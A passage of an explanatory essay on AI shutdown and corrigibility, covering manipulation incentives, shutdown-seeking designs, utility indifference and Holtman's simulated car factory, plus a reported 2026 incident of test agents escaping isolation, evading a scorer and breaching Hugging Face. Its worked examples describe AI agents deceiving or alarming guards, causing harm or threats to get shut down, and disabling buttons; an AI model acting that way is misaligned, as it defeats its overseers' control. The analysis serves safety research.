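However, some systems can influence people without considering it as an option. The recommender that agitates its users needs no concept of emotion. If agitated users click more predictably, and developers repeatedly adjust the system to get more clicks, the adjustments will favour posts that agitate. Training an agent on its overseers' approval could similarly favour behaviour that influences them, even if the agent never represents the overseers or the button. An agent too weak to plan a deception may therefore still develop habits that keep its overseers content.

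A third possibility is that the AI would lose more than it gains by influencing the guard. Engineers might let it send the guard only a few standard status messages, so that its best attempt at reassurance lowers the chance of a press by 0.05 instead of 0.4. If shutting down is worth 2 and the attempt still lowers the value of the work by 1, to 9, the AI gains 0.05 × (9 − 2) = 0.35 from fewer shutdowns. But it loses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the half of cases where the guard would not have pressed the button anyway, so it does better to carry on with its work. With these numbers, keeping the AI away from the button works because the engineers have also limited what it can tell the guard.

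This works only by a small margin. If producing the same reassurance reduces a more capable AI's payoff by only 0.1, the AI gains 0.395 and loses 0.05, so it will reassure the guard. It will also do so if the reduction stays at 1 but the work becomes worth 30, since the gain is then 0.05 × (29 − 2) = 1.35. Restricting the messages also gives the guard less information, so the engineers would have to limit how the AI can persuade the guard while leaving the guard independent ways to find out what the AI is doing.

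Finally, an agent might value nothing beyond a short horizon. If it cares only about the next hour, and people review its work once a week, a press at the next review usually can't affect anything it values, so the diagram has no arrow from the button to its utility. The horizon must end before anyone could press the button. The coffee robot's task takes only a few minutes, but somebody in the corridor may switch it off during those minutes, so it has reason to jam the switch.

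An agent that cares less about rewards the further away they are is an intermediate case. Suppose it earns 1 for each hour of work, gives each hour half the weight of the hour before, and gets nothing while it is off. All its future work is then worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which comes to 2. If the button were pressed one hour from now, the agent would lose half of that. If it were pressed ten hours from now, the agent would lose about 0.002, or what it earns in the next seven seconds. It would have little incentive to prevent the later press, but it would still do so if that took less than seven seconds away from its work.

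Short horizons also limit an agent's usefulness. An agent that values nothing that happens more than an hour from now has no reason to lay foundations for a bridge that will take a year to finish. Perez interprets Thornley's theorems as showing a similar trade-off, in which patience and other properties that make an agent useful can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

### Does an incentive matter if the agent cannot act on it?

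Even if the wire is safe, the guard has independent information, and the AI can't influence either, the AI would still get more utility if the button failed. One might reply that the button is still safe, because the AI can't act on that incentive.

Soares and colleagues disagreed, for the same reason that they rejected penalties. To them, any code that searches for ways around its programmers seems dangerous, even if the programmers expect the search to fail. The programmers base that expectation only on their own survey of the possible routes. Soares and colleagues took this seriously enough to consider a failure to produce corrigible agents sufficient reason to give up on a project.

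Their position gains some force because an AI that has looked for a way to influence its guard and found none may behave just like one that never looked. A long period without incidents wouldn't settle the matter either. Perez observes that a more capable system can better predict which attempts people would detect and correct, and may make only the others, so a fall in recorded incidents could just mean that the risk has become harder to see.

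But "seems dangerous" is an unproven judgement. The argument applies most clearly to an agent that explicitly compares plans by their consequences. Following it also requires a design that removes the incentive, which Soares and colleagues could not supply. None of the utility functions they examined met all five of their requirements. Until somebody finds such a design, a developer who accepts their argument in full would have to stop building capable agents.

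Perez uses the same technical results to argue for external safeguards. If nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, the law has to rely on permissions that limit what the agent can do before a stop is needed and on controls that work without its cooperation. Perez compares this to railway regulation. Regulators can't shorten the time a train needs to stop, but they can limit its speed and require enough distance from the next train for its existing brakes to be sufficient.

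Perez proposes several safeguards rather than relying on a single barrier. They include a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where somebody could halt it, and emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. In case a stop fails, Perez also proposes redundant channels and measures to contain and repair the damage. Even designs that target the agent's own preferences may need such support. For example, Perez cites a proposal by Benavoli and colleagues to give the stop command absolute priority over every other objective, which works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state.

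An incident in July 2026 gives some support to both sides. OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. According to Perez, the agents found a way to communicate, reached the open internet, and tried to evade their automated scorer. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

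Hugging Face's defences needed no cooperation from the agents and no knowledge of their goals, which is what Perez wants from an external safeguard. But the test environment's isolation was also an external safeguard, and it failed. As far as the investigations Perez cites could tell, the agents were not trying to escape shutdown. They seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, so an incentive unrelated to the barrier was enough to make them run into it.

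External safeguards are also often missing. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, no person or mechanism stopped the system. Among the incidents where a stop was possible in principle but didn't happen, those involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for one. In those involving harms such as fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could usually have intervened but lacked clear legal authority. These figures come only from reported incidents, so they don't show how often AI systems escape control.

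The disagreement is partly about timing. Soares and colleagues asked what to aim for when designing an agent that may become more intelligent than its designers, while Perez asks what to do about agents that companies have already deployed. A protected power switch is worth having in either case because it ensures that a decision to stop takes effect, but it can't ensure that anyone makes that decision. Perez would address that weakness by giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. Having more observers with their own sources would make the agent's influence less effective and require more effort from the agent, which is also what the restricted status messages were meant to do.

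### Safety that rests on limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how these considerations can combine in practice. It assesses whether misalignment in the company's Claude models (roughly, goals or behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) could lead to catastrophe. The report covers much more than shutdown, but its argument draws on what the models can do, what they are disposed to do, and what would stop them.

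Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. Its confidence in safeguards depends on the kind of misalignment. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown. External safeguards are therefore least certain when an agent's motives have gone wrong without anyone noticing, which is when they would matter most.

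METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based on material omitted from the public version, they believed the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

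The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. They say they clarified some wording and improved some of their methodology in response to its feedback, but changed none of their conclusions.

If they are right, these models were safe mainly because they could not do enough to cause a catastrophe, which is also why a simple agent is safe beside an ordinary off switch. This is a good reason while it remains true, but it needs to be checked again for each new model, and it is little evidence of what the same models would do with greater abilities. Anthropic lists limitations that include the possibility that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly as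 models get larger.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report published a month after the review, measures models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. On mostly software tasks, the length of task that a model completes half the time has been doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The tasks don't test persuasion or deception, so the results don't show how soon a model could reliably influence its overseers. According to the report, the capabilities it tracks are also getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to tell when a model has become capable enough to be dangerous.

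## What happens when the agent wants to be shut down?

An agent that gets more utility from being shut down than from running has a reason to alarm its guard into shutting it down. Programmers can create this incentive by accident, since the obvious way to fix an agent that resists shutdown is to increase the utility it gets from shutdown.

### How an agent comes to prefer shutdown

In the guard example, the right value for c, the utility of shutting down, was 10, and the upper threshold from Soares and colleagues' Theorem 2 was only 10.25. A programmer who set c more than 0.25 too high would have crossed it.

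Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses how much shutdown is worth to an agent. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an idealised agent that knows how its environment works and maximises its total expected reward. They defined death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, which makes death worth exactly 0. They proved that if rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, provided that some other action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

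Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.7 for a good hour and 0.2 for a bad one, and an engineer then subtracts 1 from every reward. The hours are now worth −0.3 and −0.8, and the agent still prefers good hours to bad ones. But death remains worth 0, so death has changed from the worst outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues call this surprising because shifting every reward by the same amount normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour.

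A well-chosen c can also become too high later if the agent's prospects under U_N fall sharply. When a loss cut the value of the AI's work from 10 to 4, stopping became the better result even though nobody had changed the utility function.

Thorstad describes an agent that treats a request to stop as a warning. This agent also comes to prefer being shut down, but its preference depends on evidence of danger. That is better than the other ways an agent can come to prefer shutdown, which give it a reason to seek shutdown when nothing is wrong.

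### Harm as a way to get the button pressed

A shutdown button is meant to let people stop an agent that behaves badly. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that values shutdown highly but cannot press its own button might deliberately cause harm to convince its programmers to press it.

In this version of the example with the AI and its guard, shutting down is worth 18. The table adds two actions to the earlier ones. The AI can do real damage, which ruins the work but makes the guard almost certain to press the button. It can also press the button itself, but only if the button is within reach.

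| First action | Value if unpressed | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 10 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Alarm the guard without doing damage | 9 | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| Do real damage | 0 | 0.99 | 17.82 |
| Press the button itself | – | 1 | 18 |

If the AI can reach the button, it presses the button and gets 18, and harming anyone would gain it nothing. If the engineers have sealed the button away, the AI's best remaining action is to do real damage.

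Penalizing damage in U_N makes little difference. U_N counts only if nobody presses the button, and after real damage that happens one time in a hundred. The AI would still choose damage over a false alarm even if damage had a value of −70 in U_N. The programmers could write U_S so that a shutdown is worth less after damage, but this penalty would have gaps, as the penalty for lying does.

A more reliable guard does not help either. If seeing danger raises the guard's chance of pressing the button by 0.8, creating danger is worth up to 0.8 × (18 − 10) = 6.4 to this AI, the same as hiding danger was worth to the AI that valued shutdown at 2.

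Putting the button out of reach makes things worse when the agent wants to be shut down. An agent that presses its own button breaks Soares and colleagues' third requirement, that it not cause the button to be pressed, but it only turns itself off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts down instead of doing its tasks. An agent that harms people to get shut down also breaks the third requirement, and it may violate the rule against manipulating its programmers too. Engineers who don't know whether they have set c too low or too high therefore can't tell whether sealing the room will make the AI safer.

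### An agent whose only goal is to stop

Some researchers would deliberately give an agent a preference for shutdown. Martin and colleagues suggested that an agent designed to seek its own end might destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They conceded that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to self-destruct would be a significant design challenge.

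*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops the idea into a full proposal. The AI's one final goal is to be shut down. People put barriers between it and shutdown, and remove them once it has completed useful tasks. In one example, the shutdown button sits in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and people offer the AI access to the safe in exchange for work. The AI does the work if it can't break the lock. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and turns itself off, which is better than hacking something else.

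The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits. The first is that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define shutdown as computing use below some threshold, and could train an AI to seek it by putting a button in its training environment and rewarding every press. The same goal would work for an AI that runs a business and one that does scientific research.

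Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI trained like this might come to value the button instead of the shutdown. It would then have an incentive to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Following Martin and colleagues, they suggest making rewards systematically negative as a possible remedy. When they posted a draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* on an online forum in 2023, a commenter asked what it would mean to shut down a system made up of many short-lived copies of a language model, some of them training new models. Goldstein and Robinson replied that an agent with general intelligence at or above the human level would probably have some representation of itself, and that designers could use that representation to define shutdown.

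The next benefit concerns what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. An AI with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it always has some reason to make more or count them again, which could eventually bring it into competition with people for resources. An AI that has shut down can't do anything further to make sure. It would have to entrench itself beforehand, for instance if it feared that it would get only one attempt and decided to disempower humanity first. They think a simple attempt at shutdown would be more reliable, since people might block an AI they saw trying to take over.

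This reply is persuasive when a simple attempt is available. But the proposal's barriers exist to make simple attempts fail, so the reply is weaker for an AI still stuck behind them. A commenter on the draft also worried that an AI seeking permanent shutdown might disempower humanity so that nobody could switch it back on.

Finally, the goal acts as a tripwire. If designers let an AI shut itself down only by using a dangerous ability, an AI that acquires the ability will shut down. People then learn that it had the ability without having to look inside it or catch it misbehaving. The lock on the safe detects hacking ability this way, and a shutdown procedure stored on a website would detect internet access.

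### Threats and manipulation

The agent could also get past the barriers by persuading people to press the button, as Soares and colleagues warned. Goldstein and Robinson replied in their draft that if the AI did manipulate people into shutting it down, the only result would be that it shut down, and people could start again with another. Their reply covers what happens after the button is pressed but omits what the AI does to get it pressed.

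One commenter argued that an AI seeking shutdown would have no clear reason to stop at threats, because doing harm makes people more likely to press the button, as long as the AI could do still more harm if left running. The same commenter compared two AIs that threaten to blow up a building. The first demands money for a staples factory. It has some reason not to make the threat, because people will try to switch it off and it would then lose all its future staples. The second demands to be shut down. Switching it off defuses the threat but also grants the demand, so the prospect of being switched off does not deter it.

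Another commenter proposed that people commit to giving in immediately to any plausible threat from such an AI, so that it would have no need to cause actual harm. But if people always press the button when the AI asks, the button is effectively within its reach, and an AI capable of making a plausible threat would never do any work. The commenter accepted this loss, arguing that it would push developers towards better alignment.

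In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson treat manipulation as a sign that people have designed the barriers badly. In their example, an AI meant to make cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones to get itself turned off. The designers shut it down, learn from the failure and build a version that gains less from misbehaving. One way to do this is a slow shutdown, which first leaves the AI barely running, with too little computing power for further manipulation. The AI may then judge that doing its work is the better way to reach its goal. They argue that manipulation would be a decisive objection only if someone showed that no effective set of barriers is possible.

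In the guard example, suppose a slow shutdown is worth only 10 to the AI while an ordinary one is still worth 18. Alarming the guard now gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9, which is less than the 14 from carrying on as normal. The method works here because the guard knows which presses the AI has provoked. If the AI can pass off its provocation as an accident, it still gets the ordinary shutdown worth 18. The draft suggested "happy" and "sad" shutdown buttons, with the sad one as a threat against a manipulative AI. This also depends on recognising manipulation.

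Goldstein and Robinson are right that nobody has shown effective barriers to be impossible. Their method of trial and error assumes that people can recover from the errors, though. Disturbing pictures do little harm, but an AI that can blow up a building might do so before anyone learns that its barriers were badly designed. Goldstein and Robinson are open to the possibility that no barriers would work for a superintelligent AI.

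Goldstein and Robinson also note that an AI that often talks its users into switching it off is a poor product, and that some firms would build something more useful and less safe. Developers could therefore use shutdown-seeking AIs only to test their development process, and then deploy AIs with other goals. Goldstein and Robinson admit that the deployed AIs would lack the tripwire.

### Conitzer's safety valve

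In March 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposed giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work, which it pursues if it fails at the first. The design, described in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), tries to make the harmless way of shutting down the easiest one. It is named after the valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high, because the AI willingly triggers its own shutdown when its capability is high.

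The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, and communicates with people through a narrow interface such as text messages. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and the outer one is as strong as the engineers can make it. A simple, fast shutdown button sits between the two. An AI able to do something dangerous should therefore find it easier to break out of the inner sandbox and press the button than to do anything else that would get it shut down.

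For this to work, each worrying ability needs its own way out. If the engineers are worried about unrestricted internet access, they set up a public website and tell the AI that a single visit will shut it down. If they are worried about manipulation, they provide puzzles about what other people are thinking, which are easier than manipulating someone, and a correct answer opens the inner sandbox. If the AI can manipulate people through the interface but can't get out, then according to Conitzer the inner sandbox was too strong. An AI that can manipulate people might also be able to persuade one of them to visit the website.

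This directly addresses the case in which the AI does damage because it can't press the button. It protects people from an AI that can solve the puzzles, but a less capable AI may still cause trouble. Insulting users or deleting the files it was meant to organise takes little understanding of other minds, and either might get it switched off. If shutdown strictly outranks useful work, the AI would spoil any amount of work to make a press even slightly more likely. The operators could refuse to switch off an AI that behaves like this, but then the button no longer stops misbehaviour.

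Conitzer also describes a version in which the AI's only goal is to be shut down, and people promise to shut it down if it does a reasonable job. Goldstein and Robinson propose much the same arrangement. This gives a weak AI a reason to work, as long as working seems more likely to get it shut down than making trouble.

### Destructive, delayed and incomplete shutdowns

Conitzer warns that an AI with the goal of shutting down might do so by blowing up the world. If its goal is instead to press the button, it might find a way to press it without shutting down, then gather resources to keep pressing it. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the AI's goal is to shut down by pressing the button. The engineers would also tell the AI to shut down quickly and gracefully, although specifying such things precisely is a familiar difficulty.

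The AI might also create other powerful systems before it stops, for example to make sure that it has shut down. Goldstein and Robinson considered a similar problem, in which an AI builds helpers to complete the tasks it must finish before people will shut it down. They expect the AI to worry about losing control of its helpers, just as people worry about AI, and so to build safe ones, probably with shutdown goals too. A commenter on their draft replied that the AI need only control a helper until people have approved the work and let the AI shut down. The helper could then pursue whatever goal it had. A goal that concerns only the AI's own shutdown does not rule out this outcome, which Soares and colleagues meant to exclude with their fourth requirement, on successor agents.

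The AI might also delay its shutdown to make large changes to the world first, so that its plan, or a backup plan, could not fail. According to Conitzer, a present-day language model trained to complete every objective it receives might put off the shutdown until it had finished the secondary task as well as possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another mechanism, in which imperfect training may lead an agent whose goal is shutdown to treat the steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves. The agent then has an incentive to stay on and keep taking them.

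Conitzer even considers an AI that delays its own shutdown to help other AIs shut down. It might reason that similar AIs will probably decide as it does, so its helping them is evidence that they will help it. Conitzer grants that this may seem fanciful for current systems but is not much reassured, because people are likely to misjudge how sophisticated a more advanced AI's thinking is.

### What the design has to assume

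Both proposals depend on the agent having a reason to influence a button it can't reach. A lock on a safe is a useful tripwire only if the AI will open it when it can. The proposals also give up part of corrigibility, since an agent like this may let people turn it off but refuse to let them correct it. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

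Whether the AI would press the button before doing harm remains unproved. Conitzer gives an informal theorem that people will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities, if four things hold for every dangerous set of capabilities:

- Some lesser set is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
- People finish testing an AI that falls between the two before they try anything more powerful.
- That AI immediately breaks out and presses the button.
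- People then stop building stronger AIs.

The proof takes only a few lines because the assumptions supply nearly all of the argument. The first requires engineers to foresee every dangerous ability, and the second rules out large sudden jumps in capability. The third is that the AI will not delay, build helpers or pursue another goal it picked up in training, which is most of what was in doubt. Conitzer presents the theorem as a way to make these conditions explicit and warns against false confidence in the design.

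Conitzer says we can't even prove in general that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures does no harm, because an unexpectedly powerful AI might have benefited people if it had kept running. A more worrying reason is that the goal gives the AI an incentive to provoke people into pressing the button, so an AI that would have worked quietly on its secondary task may now gain by causing trouble.

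The fourth assumption is about the operators. If an expensive AI keeps shutting itself down instead of working, they will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and switch it on again. Conitzer thinks this could be reasonable after careful study of what happened, but fears an arms race in which developers accept growing risks. Even if the stronger sandbox held for a while, people might come to depend on an AI that later reached the button. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

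Whenever the operators make the button harder to reach, an AI needs more ability to shut itself down harmlessly, but it may need no more than before to do enough damage to make people press it.

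## Can the agent be made not to care whether the button is pressed?

In the guard example, a fixed value for shutdown is safe only while the value of continued work stays close to it, and the value of continued work changes with every windfall and setback. Utility indifference instead adjusts the agent's utility function so that being shut down is always exactly as good, in expectation, as being left running. The agent then has no reason to calm or alarm the guard, whether or not it can reach the button.

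### Armstrong's random event

The idea of making an AI indifferent to shutdown comes from Armstrong's 2010 report about an AI wired with explosives. The simplest way to make the AI indifferent to the explosion would be to give its destruction the same utility as a successful defection. But the engineers would need to know how much utility the AI assigns to defection, and Armstrong points out that if they knew that, they would just set it to zero or minus infinity. He wanted an adjustment that would work without anyone understanding the AI's goals.

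Armstrong's solution uses a random event with two possible results, such as a quantum measurement. One result sets off the explosives with very high probability. He groups possible worlds that share the same history up to the event and, within each group, finds the difference in average utility between the worlds with one result and those with the other. He then adds that difference to the utility of every world with the result that triggers the explosives, and leaves the other utilities unchanged.

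Suppose that, given everything that has happened so far, the AI's expected utility is 10 if the measurement doesn't trigger the explosion and 2 if it does. Adding 8 to the utility of every world with an explosion makes the expected utility 10 in both cases. The AI still ranks the explosion worlds in the same order, since a world that was worth 1 is now worth 9 and one that was worth 3 is now worth 11. Armstrong proves that until the measurement takes place, the AI makes the same decisions whatever the probability of each result.

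The AI might still defect, but probably without first seizing the explosives, since that extra step could go wrong and would gain it nothing.

Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed and the AI can't predict the result. If the AI became certain that the measurement would destroy it, the adjustment would require the average utility of worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero. He also warned that an AI able to redesign itself might not keep the adjustment, for instance if another agent threatened to blow up any AI that had it.

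### The compensation term

Unlike a quantum measurement, a guard's decision depends on what the AI does. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an indifferent agent for a related problem, in which an agent still learning its values has a motive to manipulate the people choosing them. Soares and colleagues adapted the technique to the shutdown button.

They keep the combined utility function, which uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, but add a compensation term f(a) to U_S. Here a is the agent's first action, and each first action has its own compensation:

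f(a) = E[U_N if unpressed; a] − E[U_S if pressed; a]

E stands for expected utility. The first half of the formula is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have expected without the press, which removes its incentive to prevent the press. The second half subtracts the utility the agent would expect from U_S, which removes its incentive to cause the press.

In the guard example, carrying on as normal is worth 10 to the AI if nobody presses the button, and shutting down is worth 2. The compensation is 10 − 2 = 8, so after a press the AI gets 2 + 8 = 10. Its expected utility is 10 whether the guard presses half the time (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) or nine times in ten (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10).

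The same thing happens with any numbers. Write v_N(a) and v_S(a) for the two expectations in the formula and p(a) for the chance of a press. The expected utility of a is then

(1 − p(a)) × v_N(a) + p(a) × (v_S(a) + f(a))

Since f(a) equals v_N(a) − v_S(a), the last bracket equals v_N(a). The whole sum therefore also equals v_N(a) and does not depend on the chance of a press. The table shows the result for the four actions that leave the button alone, with shutdown worth either 2 or 18 before compensation.

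| First action | Chance of a press | f(a) if shutdown is worth 2 | f(a) if shutdown is worth 18 | Expected utility in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 0.5 | 8 | −8 | 10 |
| Reassure the guard | 0.1 | 7 | −9 | 9 |
| Alarm the guard | 0.9 | 7 | −9 | 9 |
| Do real damage | 0.99 | −2 | −18 | 0 |

The AI carries on as normal in both cases, so the programmers no longer have to guess the right value for shutdown. The compensation, f, also changes with the value of the work. If a windfall raises that value from 10 to 30, f rises from 8 to 28, and if a loss lowers it to 4, f falls to 2. An agent that acts many times needs a separate compensation for every possible history up to each action.

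The term f(a) adds the same amount to the utility of every final action, so it can't change which one is best. It follows directly that after a press, the agent acts exactly as if U_S were its only utility function (Theorem 3), which meets the first of the five requirements. It also means the definition of f isn't circular, even though its two expectations depend on the agent's final action, which the agent chooses using a utility function that contains f.

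According to Theorem 4, the agent always prefers whichever first action is worth more under U_N if nobody presses the button. It therefore won't give up any of that value, however little, to change the chance of a press. By Theorem 5, until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts like an agent that has only U_N and believes nobody will press it. If nobody does, it goes on maximising U_N, which meets the fifth requirement.

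Soares and colleagues found that the agent can still gain by linking a press to bad news, so Theorem 4 does not extend to the second and third requirements. The theorem also doesn't cover ties. If the AI could calm the guard without giving anything up, it would have no reason either to do so or to refrain.

### Alice and Bob in London

A commenter explained the idea with two people walking around London, in a reply to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post that reprints some of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. He carries a radio receiver, and Alice, who is out doing errands, carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses the button, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay is adjusted for the difference between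 the travel times to the two places from where he is at that moment.

Suppose somebody presses the button at eleven o'clock, when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral. He would have earned £40 at the bridge, and he now earns the same amount from £30 at the cathedral plus £10 in compensation. Bob has no reason to grab Alice's transmitter, either to press it or to smash it. The button doesn't need to calculate anything, because the rule can be part of Bob's contract from the start, or an actuary can work out the payment afterwards.

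The commenter arrived at this idea independently, then found that it closely resembled Armstrong's, with a known fix for the problem of bad news. The commenter thought it fully solved the narrow problem of switching an AI between two utility functions at any moment without giving the AI an incentive to control the switch, and wondered why the book treats this problem as open.

Part of the answer is that the book sets a harder goal than this, an AI that would preserve the code for switching goals and install the same button in any new robots it built. Bob builds nothing, so his story doesn't test that, but it does suggest a problem. Bob could give up one minute to take a route that passes close to both the bridge and the cathedral, so that he is ready for either. The commenter points out that he won't give up even a second, because the compensation covers any time he loses after a press.

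### The compensated car factory

Holtman tested compensation in a simulated car factory where a button press ends petrol-car production after six steps. Without compensation, the agent lobbied people to delay the press. Even when one act of lobbying could delay it by only a fifth of a step, the agent lobbied once, in the sixth step, giving up one car to gain an extra step of petrol-car production.

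Holtman's compensation is a single reward given when the button is pressed. It equals what the agent would have received from then on under its original rewards, minus what it can expect to receive under the new ones. In the factory, the agent would have received 20 a step for making ten petrol cars, but after the press it receives 10 a step for making ten electric ones. With nineteen steps left, and each step's reward counting for a tenth less than the one before, the compensation is about 86.

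The compensated agent stopped lobbying. Holtman ran it at five levels of lobbying power, from a fifth of a step per act to five steps. At every level, it made petrol cars for six steps, people pressed the button on schedule, and it made electric cars for the rest of the factory's life.

Soares and colleagues' version did not work in the same factory. Their formula calculates what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. But Holtman's agent predicts its world perfectly, so just before the press it knows the press is coming, and the formula divides by zero, which Armstrong had tried to avoid. Holtman made the simulator use zero for the undefined result, and the agent lobbied to delay the press.

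He also tried leaving out the conditions "if unpressed" and "if pressed". The resulting agent behaved well when its lobbying power was weak, but when one act could move the press by a step or more, it lobbied for an earlier press. The formula went back a step and counted the last nine petrol cars at 2 each in one half and −2 each in the other. This produced a spurious bonus of 36, which the agent tried to collect as soon as possible. Holtman's own formula avoids both errors by starting from the situation at the moment of the press, as the London rule does with Bob's location.

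In another set of runs, the agent could press the button or permanently disable it during the third step, and Holtman varied how doing so affected the number of cars it made in that step. If output fell by 1 or 2 per cent, the agent left the button alone. If output stayed the same, it was indifferent between all three options. If output rose by even 1 per cent, it either pressed or disabled the button and had no preference between the two.

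A small gain like this could easily arise in practice. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which examines a simple form of utility indifference, suggests that an AI might find another use for the shutdown button's physical parts or computing resources. It would then dismantle the button to get them, as it might with any spare equipment.

Putting the button out of reach is much more useful against an agent that doesn't care whether the button is pressed than against one that wants to control this. The indifferent agent gains nothing from controlling whether the button is pressed, so a barrier only has to be hard enough to get past that the button's materials aren't worth the effort.

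Holtman suggests a button design in which a remote operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and the agent treats a missing message as a press. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the signature by cracking the encryption or stealing the key, which would take resources it could otherwise use to make cars.

But the agent does not value its own indifference. In one run, a visitor offered it extra petrol cars if it deleted its compensation term. It refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied to postpone the button press. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the visitor had to offer just over 5,000 cars before the agent would accept. He warns that if such a penalty is too large, the agent may devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites, or give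 in to anyone who threatens to alter it.

Holtman also found a flaw in his own formula while trying to prove that it worked. The compensation subtracts what an agent with only the post-press rewards would earn in the same world. The factory agent can increase its compensation by building a device that reads its reward function and sabotages electric car production if it finds only the post-press rewards there. The device never goes off in reality, because the agent still has its full reward function after a press, but it does go off in the imagined world of the calculation, so less is subtracted. The agent then lobbies for an earlier press to collect the larger compensation sooner. Holtman fixed this with a revised formula, in which the device can't distinguish the imagined agent from the real one.

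### Neglecting shutdown

The factory agent invests as if the button did not exist, just as Bob won't lose a second to prepare for a change of destination. In one run, the agent could give up a step of production to improve the assembly line, which would then make twenty petrol cars a step. It did so in the sixth step, just before a button press it knew was coming, and never used the improvement.

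That mistake only wastes money. Soares and colleagues describe a more dangerous one, in which an agent starts a construction project and writes the software that will control the heavy machinery. Making the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button would take a little time and computing power, which the agent won't spend.

Suppose action A is to leave out the stop function and action B is to include it. If nobody presses the button, A is worth 10 and B is worth 9.9. If somebody presses it, the machines keep going after A, where U_S is −1000, and stop after B, where U_S is 0. The compensation for A is 10 − (−1000) = 1010, and for B it is 9.9 − 0 = 9.9. After a press, the agent therefore gets −1000 + 1010 = 10 if it chose A and 0 + 9.9 = 9.9 if it chose B. It picks A, even if it is almost certain that somebody will press the button.

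By Theorem 6, the agent takes any gain under U_N, however small, even if the loss under U_S is large. Increasing the penalty in U_S for runaway machinery does not help, because the compensation rises by the same amount. Without compensation, the agent would choose B whenever the chance of a press was above about one in ten thousand. Compensation removes the agent's reason to interfere with the guard, but also its reason to make sure that a press will work.

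An agent like this fails the fourth requirement, on subagents and successors. It also falls short of corrigibility in the broader sense, because it won't repair a broken shutdown button if that would delay its work by even a second. Arbital's entry explains that the same reasoning can lead a self-modifying AI to drop its own shutdown function, because a larger compensation would make up for the disaster that follows a press. This would repeat the failure of the agent that deleted its suspend code to make more paperclips.

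Holtman disputes this last step. In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent's utility function is outside the world and nothing can change it, so the agent has no need to protect it. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent judges any change to it by its current rewards. His compensation subtracts what a properly working post-press agent could earn. If the factory agent tampered with its post-press goal, it would earn less than that amount after the press, and nothing would make up the difference. In the simulation, it declined every change to its post-press rewards that would have altered what it built.

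But this protects only the agent's goals, and the agent still neglects what it needs to achieve them. In one run, the agent would lose its ability to build electric cars in the tenth step unless it gave up one car in the third. The compensated agent did not give up the car, so after the button press it built electric cars for three steps and then built nothing.

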